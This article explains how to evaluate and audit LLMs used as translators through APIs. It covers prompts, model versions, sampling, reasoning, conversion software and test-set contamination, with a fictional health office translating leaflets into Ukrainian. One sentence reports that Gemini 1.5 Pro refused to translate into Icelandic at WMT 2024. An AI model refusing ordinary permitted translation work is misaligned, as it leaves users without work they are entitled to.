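# Evaluating and auditing large language models used as translators through an API

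## How a general-purpose model translates on request, and what its user cannot see

Machine translation is the use of computer programs to translate text from one language into another. Until the early 2020s, the best programs could only translate, and their developers trained them on millions of sentences paired with translations. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, instead learn to continue text of any kind, and they translate when someone asks. The written instruction and the source text together form a translation prompt. Many of the strongest models are hosted models, which run on a company's servers. A user's program can reach them only through an API (application programming interface), which accepts the prompt and returns the translation but little else.

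A fictional public health office publishes English leaflets on vaccination, childhood fevers and safe drinking water, and now needs them in Ukrainian. It has 40 leaflets of about 600 words each (all figures are illustrative), one employee who reads Ukrainian well, and no machines that could run a large model, so it is considering a hosted one. The office is worried about mistranslations that read well but could hurt a child, such as "every four hours" for "no more than every four hours".

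### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, and the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation until it picks a token that marks the end. None of these steps is specific to translation. If training has gone well, the most likely continuation of a prompt that contains an English sentence and a request to translate it into Ukrainian is the same sentence in Ukrainian.

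For a prompt x and output tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole translation is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on the tokens already picked, so an early choice affects everything after it. Multiplying many of these probabilities gives a tiny number, so programs add their logarithms, called log-probabilities, instead. Only some APIs report log-probabilities to the user.

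Suppose a leaflet begins "Wash your hands", and the model assigns probabilities to three Ukrainian verbs: 0.60 to *мийте* (a habit), 0.30 to *помийте* (a single occasion) and 0.10 to *вимийте* (a thorough wash). The log-probability of *мийте* is about −0.51. A real tokenizer might split each verb into several tokens. How often each verb appears depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while T = 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so in principle the same prompt always yields the same translation. In *Prompting PaLM for Translation*, Vilar, Freitag and colleagues (2022) found that any other temperature tended to make the translations of Google's PaLM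 model worse.

Dedicated translation systems also produce their output token by token, and most use the same type of neural network, the transformer. *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (Hendy, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2023) describes how they differ from GPT models. A dedicated system usually has one component that encodes the source sentence and another that writes the translation, and it learns from large amounts of curated parallel text (sentences paired with their translations). A GPT model processes the instruction, source and output as one continuous string. It learns mainly from monolingual text, most of it English, and needs far more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to translate comparably well.

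PaLM's developers did not deliberately include parallel text in its training data. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) traced part of PaLM's translation ability to bilingual passages included by accident. They also showed that such a model depends on the prompt for things a dedicated system has built in, such as which language to write. When the prompt gave the language names in English and contained no worked examples, PaLM often answered in the wrong language. Writing each name in its own language improved translations out of English by 14 points on chrF, which measures character overlap with a human translation. Most of the gain came in languages with less training text, and large differences between prompts disappeared once the prompt included five examples.

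### From GPT-3 to WMT 2024

Prompted translation first drew wide attention with OpenAI's GPT-3, whose training words were 93% English. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) scored its translations with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation. From French into English, its score rose from 21.2 with an instruction alone to 33.7 with one worked example in the prompt and 39.2 with 64. From English into Romanian it reached only 21.0, against 38.5 for the best dedicated system, and the researchers suspected that the cause was a tokenizer designed for English text. PaLM followed in 2022 and seemed to rival dedicated systems on some older test sets. Vilar and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer texts and paid professional translators to mark the errors, and the dedicated systems did better. PaLM's prose was about as fluent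 as theirs, but it had more omissions, which a reader who has only the translation has little chance of noticing. The translators marked 26 major omissions in PaLM's translations from English into German, against 7 in the best system's, and 109 against 42 from Chinese into English.

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 prompted a series of studies. Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT A Good Translator?*, pasted samples of 50 sentences into its web page and found it close to Google Translate between German and English but well behind into Romanian. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored much higher in the directions they retested. Hendy and colleagues tested 18 translation directions through an API and compared GPT models with Microsoft's commercial translator and the leading entries at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, whose yearly shared tasks compare systems on new texts.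 Their main GPT model beat the best dedicated systems from German, Japanese and Chinese into English. From English into Ukrainian, given five examples, it scored 85.4 on the automatic metric COMET-22, against 86.1 for Microsoft and 88.8 for the leading WMT entry. *Findings of the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT23)* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2023) was subtitled "LLMs Are Here But Not Quite There Yet", a judgement based on only two LLM systems. A year later, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) was subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". The organisers had tested eight general-purpose models on the same texts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished in the winning group in nine of eleven language pairs. Human annotators gave its Ukrainian translation 90.5 out of 100 and the professional reference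 translation 87.3, but three systems outscored that reference, so it may simply have been weak. Into Icelandic, the best system of any kind scored 84.3, against 93.1 for the human translator, and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to translate into the language.

### The path of a request

The office's program sends each leaflet to an endpoint, a specific address and model name at which an API responds to requests. The leaflet goes through several stages before the Ukrainian translation comes back, and the office can't see most of them. Providers differ, but the stages are usually divided as follows.

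| Stage | What the user sets | What the provider reports | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instruction, source text, any worked examples | Usually a count of tokens | Often, how the tokenizer cut the text |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, where the API accepts them | Little beyond general documentation | Any text that the provider or a reseller adds |
| Routing | Endpoint and model name | A model name, and published rules for general names | Which machine and which copy of the model did the work |
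| Model | Choice of version, sometimes the amount of reasoning | Release and retirement dates | Parameters, training data, some or all of the reasoning |
| Sampling | Temperature, where the API accepts it | Log-probabilities, at some APIs | The exact procedure for picking tokens |
| Filters | Seldom anything | A refusal, sometimes with a category | The criteria and when they change |
| Returned text | Requested format and maximum length | The text and why it ended | Any alteration along the way |

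The system prompt contains standing instructions that come before the user's text. A program that calls the API directly can usually supply one. If the office instead buys a translation product that runs on another company's model, the vendor writes the system prompt, and the office may never see it.

Two model names that look alike can behave differently. A snapshot is a version that the provider says it will not alter, while a general name can point to newer versions over time. In OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, the general name gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol. Snapshot names traditionally included a date, but Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company's newer names are fixed even though they have no date, whereas claude-sonnet-4-5, also undated, pointed to the latest dated version. Providers can also update a model without renaming it. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026)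 announced such an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API.

Even a true snapshot fixes only part of the system that handles a request. Anthropic promises that the parameters and configuration behind a model name will not change, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can, and that such changes occasionally produce small differences in behaviour. Providers also withdraw snapshots. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company gave notice on 30 September 2026 that it would remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November. An office that had spent the summer testing Sonnet 4.5 would have had two months to test a replacement. OpenAI's *Deprecations* (2026) lists similar withdrawals.

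Users now have less control over sampling. For WMT 2024, the organisers set every general-purpose model to temperature zero to keep chance out of the comparison. On Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026, a request that sets the temperature can return an error. By default, the model can also write out reasoning before it answers, and the API omits that text unless the user asks for a summary, so the user may never receive many of the tokens that led to a translation. Where an API also withholds log-probabilities, the office can only estimate them from repeated outputs, for instance by sending the handwashing sentence 100 times and counting how often each verb comes back.

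Filters can stop a translation before it starts or partway through. Anthropic labels some refusals with a category, such as "bio". That category is relevant to an office whose leaflets describe infections, although Anthropic reports few false positives in it.

The returned text may contain more than the translation. Some models add explanations, so the WMT 2024 organisers told them to put the translation in quotation marks and discarded everything outside. The wording itself can also contain a watermark, a hidden mark of machine origin. A release note of 3 November 2026 lists three Claude models whose text has one. On one of them, the watermark may be missing when the user changes the temperature, which suggests that it is added during sampling. The office would have to test whether the watermark affects Ukrainian prose.

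Much of this secrecy goes away with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A contractor with suitable machines could keep the same parameters for years, write the entire prompt and read the log-probabilities directly, though the training data may still be unknown. Companies also sell access to open-weight models on their own servers. Their customers face the same hidden stages as with any hosted model, but someone else can run the downloaded parameters and compare the answers.

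### Good, still good, and from the model on the label

Three questions run together easily when an office asks whether it can trust a translation service. They need different tests.

How good the translations are depends on what the office translates. In samples tested by Jiao and colleagues, ChatGPT scored 33.2 BLEU on German medical abstracts, against 37.8 for Google Translate, but led by 44.6 to 42.9 on transcribed everyday speech. That version of ChatGPT is obsolete, and 50 sentences is a small sample. Still, a high average score on news and conversation is weak evidence that a model will translate a leaflet on fever medicine well, so the office has to test with texts like its own.

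A test measures translation quality only on the day it is run, and quality may change afterwards. Jiao and colleagues discovered this by accident when they gave two versions of ChatGPT the same instruction. From German into Chinese, the version of 16 December 2022 scored 34.5 BLEU and the version of 31 January 2023 scored 30.8. From Romanian into Chinese, the score fell from 30.8 to 27.5. They thought the update had probably made the translations worse. With so few test sentences, chance may account for some of the drop. Separating its effect from the update's takes repeated runs, which a single evaluation does not include.

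The user also cannot see whether the model named on the endpoint produced the text. A provider or reseller could serve a different model, or an altered copy, under the advertised name, a practice known as model substitution. Quality scores are poor evidence of which model was used, because a cheaper model might translate all 40 leaflets well and give the office's Ukrainian reader no reason to suspect a substitution.

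## Fixing and recording the prompt, the model version and the settings

Every translation the office receives depends on the model, the prompt, the settings and the software that carries the request. Changing any of these can change the Ukrainian text, so the office can only test them in combination. If it tests one combination in September and uses another in December, its scores are for a system it no longer runs. It therefore has to choose the combination before the test, keep it unchanged during the test, and record it.

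### The wording of the instruction

Translation has no standard prompt. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* that evaluations have used anything from a bare "Translate into" with a language name to a paragraph about nuance and cultural sensitivities. They wrote one long template for all the models they compared. It described the model as a professional translator, named the region where people would read the text, and asked for only the translation, with the paragraph breaks kept. A further instruction varied with the kind of text, asking for a neutral tone in news and precise terminology in educational material. The educational version would suit a health leaflet fairly well.

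In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) tested four prompts from systems entered at WMT 2024 on six models, using 500 segments in each of three directions, one of them Czech into Ukrainian. They also tested versions of the prompts with added misspellings, learners' English and slang. The choice among the four prompts affected the scores more than most of the realistic errors did. Damaged prompts mainly made models worse at following instructions, so that they added comments or wrote in the wrong language, while the translations themselves stayed fairly stable. Some of the differences in score therefore come from unwanted text around the translation, which needs its own tests. The office need not worry much about a typo in its prompt, but it should try more than one prompt.

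Lai and Li (2026), in *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, tested what a good prompt should contain by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2 translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País*, averaging 557 words, into Chinese. They wrote four prompts. One only asked for a translation, one added the role of a specialist translator, one described where the text had appeared, and one combined role and context in a short brief of the kind a client gives a human translator. Each prompt had Chinese, Spanish and English versions, which made 48 translations. The model received a whole editorial in each call, at temperature 0 and with no system prompt.

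Two professional translators marked the errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that records each error's type and severity, and then agreed on a single verdict. Each translation started with 10 points and lost 0.1 for each minor error, 0.3 for each medium one and 0.5 for each major one.

| Prompt | MQM score | Major style errors per translation | Mistranslations in 12 translations | BLEU |
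|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 7.84 | 2.0 | 0 | 48.80 |
| Translator's role | 8.35 | 0.9 | 3 | 48.28 |
| Publication context | 8.30 | 1.3 | 3 | 48.37 |
| Full brief | 8.66 | 0.5 | 3 | 46.59 |

The brief scored 0.82 points higher than the bare request, and nearly all of the gain was in style. Errors for awkward phrasing fell from 38 to 19, while those for unidiomatic phrasing hardly changed. BLEU ranked the prompts in the reverse order. Lai and Li think this is probably because they had only one human translation to compare with, and a restyled text departs from it. An office that had tuned its prompt on BLEU alone would have rejected the version the translators liked best.

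The bare request produced no mistranslations and each of the richer prompts produced three, which should concern a health office. Those counts are far too small to show that a brief causes mistranslation. But the scoring takes off at most half a point for any single error, so a wrong dose would lower the score no more than a clumsy sentence, and an improved average could hide it. The study is also narrow, because the twelve translations for each prompt come from only four articles, with one output per condition. Lai and Li did not keep the separate judgements that would show how often the two translators agreed. Their result is a good reason for the office to include a brief among the prompts it tries and to count errors of meaning separately.

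The language of the prompt made little difference. Spanish and English prompts both averaged 8.33 and Chinese prompts 8.20, and no two differed significantly. PaLM had been much more sensitive to the language in which a prompt named the source and target. For a recent model, the office can reasonably write its instruction in English, which more of its staff can check.

### Example translations and the amount of text per request

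A prompt can also include worked examples, and then someone has to choose them. Arcan (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation*, compared three open-weight models small enough for consumer hardware, at temperature 0, on 1,012 English sentences. Each model worked either without examples or with five. Arcan picked the five at random, or because they shared words with the sentence to translate, or because a separate program judged their meaning similar. The examples came from a different part of the dataset, so no test sentence could appear among them. Averaging Arcan's scores over the five Romance languages, on a variant of chrF called chrF++, gives these figures:

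| Model | No examples | Five random | Five with shared words | Five with similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 54.9 | 54.2 | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Mistral | 51.5 | 55.4 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters) | 56.2 | 56.9 | 57.1 | 57.1 |

Random examples raised Mistral's score by almost four points, and careful selection added less than half a point more. Llama did slightly worse with examples of any kind. Part of Mistral's gain may have come from seeing from the five examples what an answer should look like, rather than from translating better. Its BLEU score into Portuguese rose from 21.7 to 37.1 with random examples, a jump one would expect if it had been surrounding its translations with other text. These are small models, and a strong hosted one may not need examples. If the office does use them, its own approved translations are the obvious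 source, provided it keeps those leaflets out of the test.

Arcan also compared prompts that requested one language with prompts that requested all five Romance languages at once in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. Without examples in the prompt, Qwen's French scored 63.8 when requested alone and 64.1 as part of the set. Llama's French fell from 60.6 to 48.3, and the model omitted some of the requested translations. The scores cover only the translations it returned, so they understate the problem. If the office later adds Polish and Romanian to the same request, its earlier Ukrainian results may not hold.

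The office also has to decide whether to send a leaflet whole or sentence by sentence. *Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) supports sending more text at once. The researchers cut documents into overlapping pairs of neighbouring sentences, so that every sentence they scored came first in one pair and second in another. The same sentences scored lower in first position, where the model had not yet written any of the surrounding translation. When the researchers asked for the pair again, with the first attempt still in the model's context, the gap closed. In Lai and Li's editorials, the first two paragraphs similarly averaged more errors (almost 1.9 each) than the last two (1.4 each), though opening paragraphs may be harder to translate.

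Context is especially important when translating a leaflet, because "the second dose" in one paragraph may depend on a medicine named two paragraphs earlier. The office should therefore send each leaflet whole, and in a new conversation so that earlier leaflets don't affect the translation. Whole texts are harder to check against the source, which is a good reason to ask the model to keep the paragraph breaks.

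### The model version and the settings

The office should request a snapshot where the provider offers one, and record both the model name it sent and the one the API returned. Research papers vary in how well they do this. *Ladders in Chaos*, by Wu and colleagues, identifies one of its models as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, which another researcher could request for as long as OpenAI serves it. Arcan's "mistral:latest" does not identify a release on its own, because the latest release changes over time.

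Evaluators fix temperature more often than any other setting. Kocmi and colleagues, Lai and Li, and Arcan all set it to 0, while the main experiments in *Ladders in Chaos* used 1.0 to get varied translations to choose from. Scores from different temperatures are not directly comparable. If a model rejects the temperature setting, the log should read "not sent", because the provider's default may be undocumented or may change. Even at a temperature of 0, a hosted model may give different answers to the same prompt, so the office will need repeated runs to measure the variation.

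When the user sets a limit on output tokens, the model stops translating once it reaches that limit, even in the middle of a warning. With reasoning models, the hidden reasoning may count towards the same limit. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports 45 calls to Gemini models through an endpoint that Google provides for programs written for OpenAI's API. Reasoning took up 98% of the output tokens, and all of it counted against the limit. The proportion will vary with the task, but a limit based only on the expected length of the Ukrainian text is too low. The office should set a generous limit and record why each output ended.

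Reasoning before answering can make a model translate worse. *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with and without reasoning as they translated from English into nine languages, and scored the results with the automatic metric XCOMET-XL. Reasoning lowered the average score by 0.3 points for Claude 4 Opus, 1.0 for Command A Reasoning, 1.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.8 for DeepSeek-R1. It helped in only one of the 36 comparisons, when Claude translated into Persian.

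To find out why, the researchers examined the models' reasoning. The models tended to split the text into segments and translate each in turn, without considering alternatives or going back to correct anything. As a rough measure of how often the models changed course, the researchers searched for the words "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are common when models solve mathematical problems, and found few. They also gave two of the models reasoning that other models had written. Reasoning from Claude helped DeepSeek-R1 but not Command A.

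They then trained Command A Reasoning on 28,000 examples whose reasoning followed a translator's routine of drafting, checking for accuracy, revising for fluency and producing a final version. Its average score rose from 77.3 to 82.0. Training on the same final translations without those steps raised it to 81.5, so most of the improvement came from the better translations, and the structured reasoning added only half a point.

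A user of a hosted model cannot retrain it, so the comparison with and without reasoning is the part that matters to the office. No human judged the translations, none of the nine languages was Ukrainian, and all four models date from 2025. Claude's loss of 0.3 is also below the half point that Rajaee and colleagues regard as noticeable to a reader. The comparison is therefore too limited to show that reasoning harms translation in current models, but the office can conclude that more reasoning, which costs more and takes longer, is not automatically safer. It should test the lowest setting and a higher one on the same leaflets, and treat them as two different systems.

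### Procedures that use several calls

Extra computation can also go into repeated attempts. For WMT 2026, a team at the University of Amsterdam built a system entirely from prompts to commercial models. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. It works as follows for each source text:

1. GPT-5.4 translates the text. A second prompt asks it to translate again "to make it better", with its latest version in view, and the program repeats this until there are eight versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash separately produces eight more.
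2. Gemini 3.5 Flash then acts as a model judge, that is, a language model prompted to compare translations. It sees the source and two versions from the same model, and names a winner or declares a tie. Because such judges can favour a position, it judges every pair twice, with the order swapped.
3. A version's score is its wins minus its losses over both orders. The highest scorer from each model goes through.
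4. Each of the two winners meets all eight versions from the other model, again in both orders, and the better total decides the final translation.

Judging each text takes 56 calls for each model's own versions and 30 for the last round, or 142 in total. The 16 translations bring this to 158. The office's 40 leaflets, sent whole, would take 6,320 calls instead of 40.

There is fairly good evidence that a second attempt improves a translation. In *Ladders in Chaos*, the first, second and third versions from GPT-4o-mini averaged 82.2, 82.9 and 82.9 on the automatic metric COMET. For the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, human annotators also preferred the second version to the first in accuracy, fluency and style. Scores levelled off after about five rounds, and some fell. The researchers attribute part of the early gain to the model being able to see a complete translation while it writes the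 opening of the second version, an effect they had already seen with pairs of sentences.

Many rounds of revision put accuracy at risk, which matters more for leaflets than for most texts. When a selection program picked the best of 30 successive versions, annotators found the result more fluent but less accurate than the best of 30 independent attempts. Wu and colleagues suspect that the source text loses influence as the model keeps rewriting its own work. They warn that users have difficulty detecting when a fluent translation is unfaithful, which is the office's worry about "every four hours".

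The judge also doesn't reliably find the best version. The Amsterdam team tested it on sets of eight translations that people had already scored. Its first choice matched the human favourite for 36% of texts from English into Russian and 20% into Chinese. That was better than the automatic metrics the team tried, and a random pick would match 12.5% of the time. The eight translations came from different systems, though. Eight successive versions from one model are probably more alike, which would make the best one harder to identify.

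If the office used such a procedure, it would be testing the procedure as a whole. It would need to log both models, the revision prompt, the number of rounds, the judge's prompt and the rule for ties. The office could afford to try a modest variant with one extra round.

### Software between the office and the model

Each company's API expects a different format, so an office that wants to compare models from several companies can use conversion software. The office writes its request once, and a library or an intermediate server rewrites it for each provider. However, the software can lose part of the request without showing an error message.

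Liu and colleagues built a checker to detect changes made by programs that convert requests from one format to another. They passed 51 kinds of request through five widely available conversion programs, one of them in two versions, and captured the output on a dummy server before it reached any model. Of 685 completed conversions, 127 (18.5%) had silently changed information about the prompt, the roles in the conversation or the available tools, although the receiving format could express the original. All 127 passed the researchers' check for valid formatting, so a test that only checks whether a request is well formed would miss them.

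Partway through a conversation, researchers in one experiment inserted a system instruction that disabled a tool. Two configurations of the software kept the instruction intact, and two rejected the request with an error, which at least alerts the user. One deleted the instruction, and another, the popular library LiteLLM, changed it to an ordinary user message. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite refused to use the tool in all 11 trials with the instruction in place, and in none after it was deleted. Changing it to a user message did less harm, and models still refused in five of the six combinations of model and position tested.

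Some software also dropped the top_p setting, which restricts the choice of each token to the most likely candidates. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejects requests that include top_p, so dropping it turned ten errors into ten successful answers, but a tester would have recorded a setting that never reached the model. Google's own compatible endpoint kept only the last of two system messages placed at the start of a request. If the office put "keep every dose and time limit exact" in one message and its style guide in the next, Gemini would have received only the style guide.

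The requests in this study combined many unusual features, so the 18.5% is not an estimate of how often an ordinary translation request goes wrong. When the researchers replayed real requests from coding programs, the comparable figure was 4 in 98. Not every loss affects the result, and in a test on school mathematics problems they detected no drop in accuracy. They did not test translation between human languages.

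Even if the software rarely loses part of a prompt, though, the loss can mislead a comparison of models. If the software delivered the whole prompt to one model but dropped the style instructions for another, the office's reader would prefer the first model's leaflets, and the office would credit the model with a difference that the software had made. Researchers call this kind of hidden cause a confounder. The surest remedy is to call each provider's own API directly. If that is too much work, the office can use Liu and colleagues' method, which is to point the software at a dummy server and compare what arrives with what the office meant to send. It should repeat the check after every update, because the software's behaviour changes between versions. Maintainers fixed seven of the 26 problems that the researchers reported, for example.

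Some intermediate servers can also switch providers. Bifrost, for example, by default sends a failed request for an Anthropic model to another provider and returns the answer in Anthropic's format. The switch is visible only in the response headers, the technical lines sent with the answer, so the office should save those as well.

### One prompt for every model, or one each

Testers comparing models must also decide whether to give every model the same prompt. Kocmi and colleagues used one template and one script for every model. This is simple and transparent, and it prevents testers from taking more trouble over a model they favour.

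Using the same prompt for every model can still favour one of them. Schmidtová and colleagues found that the best prompt for one model could be the worst for another. GPT-4o-mini did well with a prompt divided by "###" marks, while the other models tended to copy parts of it into their answers. Another prompt suited Qwen 2.5 and EuroLLM best but led Gemini to write more often in the wrong language. In Arcan's figures, Llama scores more than three points higher than Mistral when the prompt has no examples, but more than one point lower when it has five random examples.

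The alternative is to find a good prompt for each model first. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a benchmark of word-level translation in many languages, did this for its six models with small trials in Spanish, assuming that a model unable to do the task in Spanish would be unlikely to manage it in a language with less training text. That may be true of ability, but the prompt that works best in Spanish may not work best in other languages. Separate prompts can also lead to unequal effort, since a model tested with twenty prompts has an advantage over one tested with two. And if the testers choose a prompt using the same texts on which they report results, the chosen prompt's score will be partly luck.

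The right design depends on the question. The office wants to know which service will give it the best leaflets, and it will be free to adapt its prompt to whichever model it buys. It should therefore choose a prompt for each model by trying the same four candidates on a few leaflets that are then left out of the test. Also running one plain prompt on every model costs little and shows how much of any difference between models depends on the wording. The office should take the same care when a provider retires a model, because a prompt tuned for the old model may not suit its replacement, and a test with that prompt alone could make a good replacement look bad.

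### A log entry for one leaflet

The log has to contain the exact text of the prompt, since a description such as "asked for a formal translation" would not let anyone repeat the test. It also has to contain a checksum of the source file to prove which file the office used. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. A colleague could use the entry below to send the same request again for as long as the provider serves the snapshot, although the translation might be worded differently. The model, the files and all the figures are illustrative.

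| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Fever leaflet, run 1 of 5; 1 December 2026, 09:14 UTC |
| Source | fever-07.txt, version of 12 November 2026, 612 words; checksum in the run folder |
| Access | Provider's own API, called directly; full address in the saved request |
| Model name sent | example-model-2026-09-01, a snapshot |
| Model name returned | example-model-2026-09-01 |
| System prompt | "You are a professional translator of public health information from English into Ukrainian." |
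| User's message | "Translate the leaflet below for Ukrainian-speaking parents with no medical training. Use plain, polite Ukrainian. Keep every dose, number, time limit and warning exact. Keep the paragraph breaks. Return only the translation." The whole leaflet follows after one blank line. |
| Example translations | None |
| Conversation | New for this leaflet; no earlier messages |
| Temperature and top_p | Not sent; this model rejects both |
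| Reasoning | "Low", the lowest setting available; no summary requested |
| Length limit | 8,000 output tokens, including reasoning |
| Output | 2,140 tokens, of which 310 were reasoning; the model ended the text itself |
| Calls | One; no retry, no revision, no model judge |
| Software | Office script 1.4 and the provider's Python library 2.3.1; no conversion software |
| Choice of prompt | Office tried four prompts on three other leaflets on 24 November and kept this one; all twelve outputs are in the folder |
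| Editing before scoring | None |
| Saved files | Request exactly as sent; complete response with headers and request number |

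## Choosing source texts that are new to the model and hard enough

Even a carefully recorded test can mislead if the office chooses the wrong texts. A model may have learned a test set's translations during training, a problem called contamination, and its score then partly reflects memory. The texts may also be so easy that every system does well on them. *HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 22 systems on FLORES-200, a public test set with human translations in about 200 languages. From Chinese into English, all 22 scored between 87 and 95 out of 100, which gives a buyer little basis for choosing between them. Choosing new texts doesn't ensure that they are hard, or the reverse, so a tester has to deal with the two problems separately.

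### Sources, translations and pairs

How much contamination matters depends on whether the model's training data included the source text, its translation, or both. The data might include only one of the office's English leaflets, or only a Ukrainian version from a clinic's website. A bilingual web page or a published test set contains both, and a model trained on such pairs can learn to produce the translation when given the source.

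Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, compared these cases by contaminating models on purpose. They trained two models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 325 billion tokens each. They found about 10% of their test examples already in the training data and removed those from the test. They then resumed training from saved copies of the half-trained models, with examples from WMT 2023 mixed in. Some copies got only the sources, some got only the reference translations, and some got both in the same format as the test prompt. They also varied when the examples appeared and how often (1, 10 or 100 times).

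Paired source and target examples raised the smaller model's scores by up to about 9 BLEU and the larger model's by up to 30. Some of that gain could have been real improvement, because good translations are also good training material. The researchers therefore tested the same models on WMT 2024, which none of them had seen. The average gain was up to 26 points larger on the contaminated texts than on the clean ones, so the models had largely memorised the answers. Sources alone or targets alone had small effects that varied by language.

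When the source and target appeared at different points in training, scores rose more than with the target alone, but less than with the formatted pair. This is relevant to any organisation that publishes its English and Ukrainian pages separately. Contamination also inflated scores more when translating out of English, as the office does, than into it. Each condition had only one training run, and Kocyigit and colleagues warn that the effect may not keep growing beyond 8 billion parameters, so nobody can correct a hosted model's score by subtracting a figure from this experiment.

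Memorised translations can also inflate scores in translation directions the model was not trained on. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, studied Bloomz, an open-weight model whose developers had listed FLORES in its training data. On FLORES, it scored between 40 and 90 BLEU into eight languages, but it scored close to zero on two other test sets from English into Malayalam, Odia and Tamil. It also scored more than 10 BLEU into a few languages from Ewe and Maori, which it had not learned. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 on FLORES pairs with English on one side until it had memorised them. BLEU rose by up to 16 points in most directions between two non-English languages, while COMET, which compares meaning, fell in nearly all of those directions.

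Rewording the source does not make an old test set safe to use. Bloomz still often scored above 60 BLEU into Tamil when Tan and colleagues gave it sources that Llama had retranslated from Portuguese. Replacing every name in the source lowered Bloomz's scores by 10 to 20 points. Llama, the uncontaminated comparison model, also lost about 10 points, partly because the researchers scored both models against the original translations, which kept the old names. A drop after such a change is therefore a hint of memorisation, but its size means little without an uncontaminated model for comparison.

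### Why the training data stay out of reach

Kocyigit and colleagues could search their own training data, but the office cannot search a hosted model's, because the provider keeps it private. The office could ask the model to complete a sentence from a known test set, but a failure proves little. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) point out in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* that some providers filter out answers that closely match training text, and that a model can benefit from texts it cannot recite.

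Balloccu and colleagues also found that researchers had themselves leaked data to OpenAI. They reviewed 212 papers that tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 up to October 2023. For 90 of them, researchers had used ChatGPT's web page, as Jiao and colleagues did for their translation samples, and so exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on text entered there. OpenAI said that it did not train on text sent through its API, although its policy had allowed this before March 2023.

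It is not known whether OpenAI trained on any of these samples. If the results of Kocyigit and colleagues apply, researchers who enter only a source text disclose the less harmful half of the test pair, but some had also included the correct answers as examples. The office should read the provider's current terms before sending anything, and keep its reference translations out of every request to a model it may test later.

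More recent work tests for contamination from outside the model. For *Cultivar*, Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 replace the people, places and customs in 200 FLORES sentences with local equivalents, such as German ones in the German version. People who had lived in each place corrected the results. Each new sentence kept its original structure but had its own English reference, so a correct translation no longer lost points for using the new names.

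The researchers ran 32 open-weight models on both versions. Most scored within 2 BLEU of their original result, but Aya Expanse 8B lost 8.9 points and Seed-X-PPO-7B lost 9.7. On the original sentences, these two had beaten much larger models. Yet words from the old references were not clearly more common in their output than in other models', so there is no direct evidence that they had memorised the text. They may instead have adapted to the style and sentence structure of FLORES. A Chinese speaker counted about as many errors in Seed-X's output as in that of another model of similar size, even though Seed-X scored several BLEU points higher, which fits that explanation.

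This comparison needs only a model's output, so it would work through an API. It is most useful for someone who has to rely on a public test set. Chen and colleagues also left out sentences dominated by numbers or medicine, the kinds the office cares about most. For the office, it is simpler to use texts that no model can have seen.

### How WMT 2025 gathered its texts

The organisers of WMT try to stay ahead of the training data by collecting new texts every year. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe a set made of whole documents, all originally written in the source language. Text that is itself a translation tends to be unnaturally worded, which can distort a test. Professional agencies then produced most of the reference translations. For English into Ukrainian, the texts came from four domains:

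| Domain | Source of the English texts | Words | Documents | Selected for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Opinion pieces from February 2025 | 8,917 | 14 | Yes |
| Social media | Mastodon conversations from March and April 2025 | 8,925 | 9 | Yes |
| Speech | Automatic transcripts of YouTube clips | 9,007 | 62 | Yes |
| Literature | Two chapters of an amateur story published in April 2025 | 9,921 | 2 | No |

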